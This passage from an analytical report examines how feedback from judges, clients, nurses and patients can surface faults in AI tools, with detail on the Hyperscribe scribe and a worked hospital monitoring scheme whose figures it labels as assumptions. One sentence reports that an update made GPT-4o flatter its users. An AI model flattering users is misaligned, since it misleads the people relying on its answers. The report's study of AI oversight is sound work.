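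Judges are well placed to notice this. They have legal training, read both sides' arguments and have no stake in who wins. But a judge often doesn't know whether a lawyer used AI on a brief, and rating a company's product during a case could make the judge look partial. Judges' written orders are a more realistic source of feedback, and work much like event reports in hospitals.

Judges can also fail to act on a warning. Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*, reports that a California trial judge put a party's bogus citations into a ruling despite an earlier alert about them.

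### Confidentiality and privilege

Public court filings are easier to evaluate than advice to clients because anyone can read the filings. Lawyers must keep clients' information confidential, and legal privilege generally lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. A client who shares the lawyer's advice with outsiders can lose the privilege.

An ordinary feedback form could therefore cause harm. Suppose a client writes that the AI system "missed the problem with my signature", and the firm sends the form to the system's vendor. An opponent who learned of the comment might demand to see it and argue that it was no longer privileged. Fixed-choice questions with no facts about the case would reduce the risk but make concerns much harder to investigate. A safer arrangement is for the firm to keep detailed comments in the client's file, have its own lawyers investigate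 them, and send the vendor only a description of the fault that reveals nothing about the client. Feedback from model clients avoids this risk because their legal problems are invented.

*Access and Fairness*, the National Center for State Courts' guide to surveying people who use the courts, lists fears about anonymity and confidentiality among the reasons for low response rates. A large firm can combine answers from hundreds of clients before anyone sees them, but a lawyer who works alone and closes three cases a month can usually guess who wrote what. A client who still needs that lawyer may prefer not to answer.

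## What happens after the feedback, and a worked scheme for one hospital

If nobody acts on honest feedback, the nurse or client who took a risk to give it did so for nothing. When the feedback is about a doctor, that one person has to decide to behave differently, and researchers have rarely checked whether that happens.

### Whether feedback changes doctors

Ferguson, Wakeling and Bowie (2014), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of multisource feedback in improving the professional practice*, searched 3,425 articles and found 16 adequate studies of whether doctors changed after multisource feedback. In 15 of them, the only evidence was the doctors' own account of what they had changed or meant to change. In one of those 15, 42% of 356 physicians said they intended to communicate differently with patients, but nobody followed up to check. The 16 studies also overlap, since five cover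 the same group of family doctors and two others report on a single project.

The exception was a randomised trial with 36 paediatricians. Half of them received a report on ratings from parents and nurses, assessed themselves and had a coaching session. Compared with the control group, they improved by 35% at communicating with patients and families (95% confidence interval 11% to 58%). They also completed tasks more punctually and showed more responsibility. The control group had neither the ratings nor the coaching, so the trial can't show whether the ratings would have worked alone.

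Ferguson and colleagues found that doctors were more willing to act on feedback when a mentor or coach discussed the results with them, when raters had written comments, when several raters made the same comment, and when the doctors believed the raters knew their work. In two of the studies, family doctors acted more on feedback from patients than on feedback from colleagues, perhaps because patients see more of a family doctor's work.

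Generous ratings give doctors little reason to change. For *Challenges in multisource feedback*, Sargeant, Mann and colleagues (2007) interviewed 28 family doctors who had received this kind of feedback. Fifteen took it as confirmation that they were doing well and changed nothing. The other thirteen saw some criticism in it, and seven of them reported a change, usually in how they communicated and least often in clinical competence.

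The Boston surgeons whose reviews researchers compared with malpractice claims seem more responsive. According to HCPLive's *Multidisciplinary Feedback Improves Surgeons' Performance*, 60% of those who answered a survey six months later said the feedback had led them to change their practice. But only 118 of the 385 surgeons answered, so about 71 reported a change, or 18% of everyone reviewed. If all the surgeons who didn't answer had also changed, the figure would be 88%.

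The reviewers' answers are a partial check. About a third of those who replied had seen a change that seemed related to the reviews, mostly in service, openness and humility. But only 36% of the reviewers replied, and the surgeons had picked some of them. There was no comparison group of surgeons who received no feedback.

### Changing every copy at once

When a developer corrects an AI scribe's instructions, the notes of every clinician who uses it can improve the same day, whereas a surgeon who stops snapping at nurses improves one operating theatre. But the developer first has to accept that a complaint describes a fault. Bad corrections also spread as fast as good ones, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

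*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this process for a scribe. It describes Hyperscribe, which the company Canvas Medical built into its electronic health record to turn consultations into structured chart entries, such as diagnoses or medication orders. Clinicians could type comments during or after a visit, and they left 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while praise rose from 14.3% to 45.0%.

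Eight comments were about statements credited to the wrong speaker. One clinician wrote that a history was nearly perfect but recorded the father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. The company logs each stage of processing, and its engineers traced the fault to the stage that turns the transcript into instructions for the chart. The prompt for that stage was vague about who was speaking. The engineers rewrote it to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. Only two comments about the problem came in after that.

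Another 22 comments were about the controls and workflow. For example, a clinician who had paused a recording had to resume it before stopping it. The engineers redesigned the buttons. The fault was more of a nuisance than a danger, but it shows that users can report problems that expert review misses. The expert reviewers who scored Hyperscribe's notes could not have found it, because it left no trace in a note.

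### How much the Hyperscribe figures prove

Of the nine authors, four are employees or contractors of the vendor, Canvas Medical, and the other five evaluated notes in a project that the company funded. These ties are a reason to look closely at what the figures measure, though they don't make the figures wrong.

The fall from 79% to 30% is in the share of comments that report errors, not the share of notes that contain them. Shah and colleagues don't give the number of visits or comments in each month, so the number of error reports could have fallen or risen. The percentages would fit 33 error reports among 42 comments in September and six among 20 in December, but they would fit 11 among 14 and 12 among 40 equally well. Clinicians who disliked Hyperscribe may also have stopped using it by December, leaving the satisfied ones to comment.

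The evidence for the speaker fix is weak too. If the fix had done nothing and half of all comments came after it, there would be a 14% chance that two or fewer of the eight complaints came after it. The fix probably helped, given the engineers' explanation of the fault, but eight complaints are too few to estimate by how much.

Counting comments also treats every error as equally serious. The company's examples of problems needing longer investigation include a case where data from one patient had contaminated another's, and the cause was unclear. A single report like that matters more than 22 about workflow, but it would barely change a monthly percentage.

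Hyperscribe's separate benchmark tests don't settle the matter. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and a language model used them to score the notes from seven versions of the system. The first four versions, which included changes to the prompts and output structure, had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%. The fifth switched to newer language models and scored 94.7%, and the last two scored about the same. Shah and colleagues suggest that the newer models contributed more to the gain than the prompt changes did.

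The deployment shows that a developer can turn a clinician's comment into a targeted fix within one release, but not how much safer the notes became. A stronger test would give a fix to half the clinicians first, then have reviewers count wrong-speaker errors per 1,000 notes for each group.

### A scheme for one hospital's AI scribe

The hospital in this example has 200 clinicians who together produce 30,000 notes a quarter with an AI scribe. Those figures are assumptions, as are the response rates, error rates and most of the times below. A hospital should replace them with its own data after the first quarter.

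The patient safety office runs the scheme, because the vendor and the manager who led the project both have an interest in the result. Each quarter it draws 1,000 signed notes at random from the usage log. For each note, it writes to the clinician who signed it, to the patient, and to a nurse, pharmacist or other clinician who has since used it, if there is one. It also asks every clinician who has stopped using the scribe why they stopped.

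| Who answers | Questions | Notes asked about | Assumed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who signed | What did you correct before signing? Have you since found anything wrong? | 1,000 (about five per clinician) | 600 |
| Patient, who receives the note two weeks after the visit | Is anything wrong about your history, medicines or allergies? Did everything described here happen? Is anything important missing? | 1,000 | 200 |
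| Nurse, pharmacist or next clinician | Did anything in the note conflict with what you saw or with your own records? | 300 | 150 |

The last question on each form is whether the error could have harmed the patient, and a "yes" is a concern flag. Errors that someone caught in time should count. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, points to guidance that counts near misses, unsafe recommendations and performance failures as AI safety events. The form also has separate boxes for "I checked and found nothing wrong" and "I did not check", since a blank could mean either.

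Nobody gives the scribe a mark out of five, because the hospital isn't ranking products.

A random sample would include few patients who speak little English, and those patients are less likely to reply, so the office telephones 100 extra patients who had an interpreter at their visit. It reports their answers separately. Anyone can also flag any of the 30,000 notes at any time. If clinicians comment as often as the San Francisco physicians did, about 280 comments will arrive each quarter.

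The record system automatically attaches the scribe's version number to every answer. The contract needs a clause for this, because vendors don't always announce changes. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) lists systems that drift as vendors "quietly update them" among the hard problems its working group on scribes repeatedly encountered.

Even with version numbers, the survey is too small to judge most updates. Suppose an update arrives halfway through a quarter, and reviewers confirm six serious errors before it and 12 after. Even if the update had no effect on the error rate, chance alone would put at least 12 of the 18 errors in the second half about 12% of the time. The hospital should also keep a few hundred recordings, with patients' consent, and run each new version on them before clinicians use it.

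### Reviewing the flags and looking for misses

Clinicians who had no part in the visit check every flagged note against the transcript, and listen to the recording where the transcript is unclear. Each reviewer first reads the note without knowing whether anyone flagged it and writes down any errors. The reviewer then opens the flag and looks into the complaint, telephoning the patient if necessary. If the reviewer accepts an error only at this second step, expert review alone would have missed it.

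The reviewers also read 225 notes, chosen at random from those that nobody flagged. One quarter might look like this, with invented results:

| Notes in the random sample | Number | Reviewed | Serious errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by anyone | 100 | 100 | 12 (four of them only after opening the flag) | 12 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 225 | 2 | 8 |

The two errors in 225 unflagged notes imply about eight among all 900. The flags therefore caught about 12 of 20 serious errors, a sensitivity of 60%. Reviewers reading all 1,000 notes without flags would have found about 16. At this hospital, flags and expert review would each miss errors that the other found.

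One quarter of data is too little to rely on. Because of chance in the unflagged sample, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 30% to 92%. If the next three quarters gave the same results, the range would narrow to 43–78%. The estimate also overstates the share of errors that get flagged, because the reviewer will miss unflagged errors that only the patient could recognise.

Reviewers need the recording for this, and the vendor may have deleted it. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* notes that some vendors delete audio immediately, while others keep it for about 90 days. A hospital that waits two weeks before writing to patients would need the patients' consent and an arrangement with the vendor to keep the sampled recordings for perhaps two months.

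### Who makes the fixes

One named person owns the list of confirmed faults and can switch off the scribe in a department. This should not be the project lead, because switching it off would mean admitting that their own purchase was failing. The owner of the list sends the vendor a description of each fault, the version number and, where privacy rules allow, the relevant part of the transcript.

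The owner can make some repairs without the vendor, such as changing a note template, replacing a bad microphone or telling clinicians to write the physical examination themselves.

The vendor should not be able to close a complaint alone. Canvas Medical's records for Hyperscribe list six improvements and seven cases of "customer education", in which the company judged that the system was working as designed and the clinician had expected something else. The company may have been right each time, but in this scheme a hospital reviewer has to agree before the owner removes a fault from the list.

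After a fix, reviewers check notes in which the fault could recur. If the fault used to affect one in 100 such notes, about 300 in a row without it would be good evidence that the rate has fallen. The owner then tells the person who reported the fault what changed, since people who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

### Staff time

The 20 minutes for each expert review is close to the 18 minutes that clinicians typically spent on a case in the Hyperscribe benchmark, although their task was somewhat different. The other times are guesses.

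| Task each quarter | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Signing clinicians' answers | 600 at 1 minute | 10 |
| Other staff's answers | 150 at 2 minutes | 5 |
| Calls to patients who used an interpreter | 100 at 15 minutes, with two staff | 50 |
| Sorting comments that people volunteer | 280 at 3 minutes | 14 |
| Expert review of flagged notes | 180 at 20 minutes (100 from the sample, 60 from volunteered comments, 20 from calls) | 60 |
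| Expert review of unflagged notes | 225 at 20 minutes | 75 |
| Second opinion on possible serious errors | 60 at 20 minutes | 20 |
| Owner of the fixes | One day a week | 104 |
| Total | | 338 |

This is a lot of work for one hospital. CHAI suggests that a scribe should save at least 0.9 minutes of documentation per appointment, or 450 hours over 30,000 notes, and the scheme would use three-quarters of that time.

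A health system with ten times as many notes could keep the same sample sizes, and its main extra work would be handling more volunteered comments. It would need about 640 hours, or 14% of the time saved. Small hospitals that use the same scribe would do better to share one sample and one team of reviewers. A hospital that can't do that could halve the unflagged sample, but it would then know even less about what it misses.

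### When to stop

The hospital should write its stopping rules before the first results arrive, because a scribe that clinicians like will be hard to withdraw. The thresholds here are again assumptions.

- If one patient's information appears in another's note, the owner switches the scribe off everywhere until the vendor finds the cause.
- If an error in a signed note contributes to serious harm, the owner switches it off in that department while reviewers investigate.
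- If the vendor hasn't fixed a confirmed serious fault within 30 days, clinicians stop using the affected function.
- If reviewers confirm 20 or more serious errors among the sample's flagged notes in a quarter, no new department gets the scribe until they know why. If this happens two quarters running, the hospital uses its right to end the contract.

The limit of 20 assumes a usual count of 12. The count would reach 20 about 2% of the time if nothing had changed, and 82% of the time if the true rate had doubled. A campaign encouraging people to report could also push the count that high, so the reviewers should check whether errors in unflagged notes have risen as well.

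The hospital can use these rules to detect deterioration, but not to judge whether the usual rate is acceptable. For that, it needs to compare the rate with the one in notes that its clinicians write without the scribe. Reviewing 225 of those notes once, before the launch, would take another 75 hours.

The surveys also need a stopping rule. If nurses and other staff return 600 forms in a year and none reveals a serious error that reviewers would have missed, the true rate of such discoveries is probably below one in 200 forms. The hospital should then change the questions or stop the surveys, but keep the button that lets staff volunteer comments.

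### What official guidance asks for

A US hospital could follow the main official guidance on deployed AI without ever asking a nurse or patient to rate an AI tool. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published this voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025. It recommends that hospitals test their tools regularly, check those that inform clinical decisions more often, and set up channels for reporting problems to vendors. It also recommends confidential reporting of AI safety events to an independent organisation. It mentions staff and patients as possible members of the team that oversees AI.

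The Joint Commission turned this into a voluntary certificate in June 2026. The certificate covers a hospital's governance and monitoring but does not validate individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that they had avoided being too prescriptive so that small hospitals could take part. They considered specifying who should sit on the governing team but dropped the idea because in some hospitals one person does several jobs. This worry seems reasonable given the worked scheme's 338 hours.

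CHAI's own advice goes further. A slide in its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) recommends that clinics open a channel for feedback and concerns about AI and set clear criteria for taking a tool out of use. Christopher Lee, a nurse who helped write CHAI's governance playbooks, says in its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that the process ensured that they explicitly name nurses among those who should be represented. But one nurse on a committee can't know what 200 others have seen, so representing nurses is not the same as surveying them.

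CHAI's testing framework for scribes is the closest thing to multisource feedback. It recommends surveying clinicians about satisfaction and workload, and suggests patient surveys as one way to measure whether the scribe improves the visit. It warns against treating clinicians' preference for AI summaries as evidence that the summaries are correct. Under the framework, any error in a finalised note that could cause moderate or severe harm should trigger a safety review and a search for the cause. This rule is stricter than the worked scheme, and applying it there would require at least 14 such investigations a quarter. Vendors of scribes were among the leaders of the group that wrote the framework, which may explain some of its choices, although this rule does not favour vendors.

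Professional bodies ask for less. *Best Practices for Ambient Listening*, from the US medical informatics association AMIA, suggests having users rate a scribe's accuracy if the product has no built-in measure. The American Medical Association (AMA) tells organisations in a toolkit to track user satisfaction and encourage feedback. The toolkit's minimum monitoring team is a clinical champion, a data expert and an administrator.

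Regulators leave open whether nurses and patients should rate AI scribes. The US Food and Drug Administration does not currently regulate the scribes as medical devices, according to CHAI's *Ambient AI*, so its rules on monitoring devices don't apply to them. The European Union treats a scribe that generates or shapes clinical records as medical device software. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, some of which may come from the hospitals using it. The Act doesn't require this data to include nurses' or patients' ratings.

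A proposal to license clinical AI much as states license clinicians has the same gap. Eric Bressman and colleagues published it in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025, and Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises it. An AI system would pass tests of defined skills, then go through a supervised pilot at an approved health system, which Bressman and colleagues compare to a doctor's residency. Once licensed, it would take updated tests every year. A licensing board would receive its clinical performance figures and any complaints, and could put the system on probation, demand changes or revoke its licence.

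Complaints would let patients and nurses give some feedback, but only when they chose to complain. The summary's list of what human clinicians must do to stay licensed doesn't include multisource feedback either, so the proposal may have carried over a gap in the American system that the British one doesn't have. If regulators adopted the licensing plan, the supervised pilot would be the obvious place to add similar feedback, since a limited number of hospitals would be watching the AI system closely before wider use.
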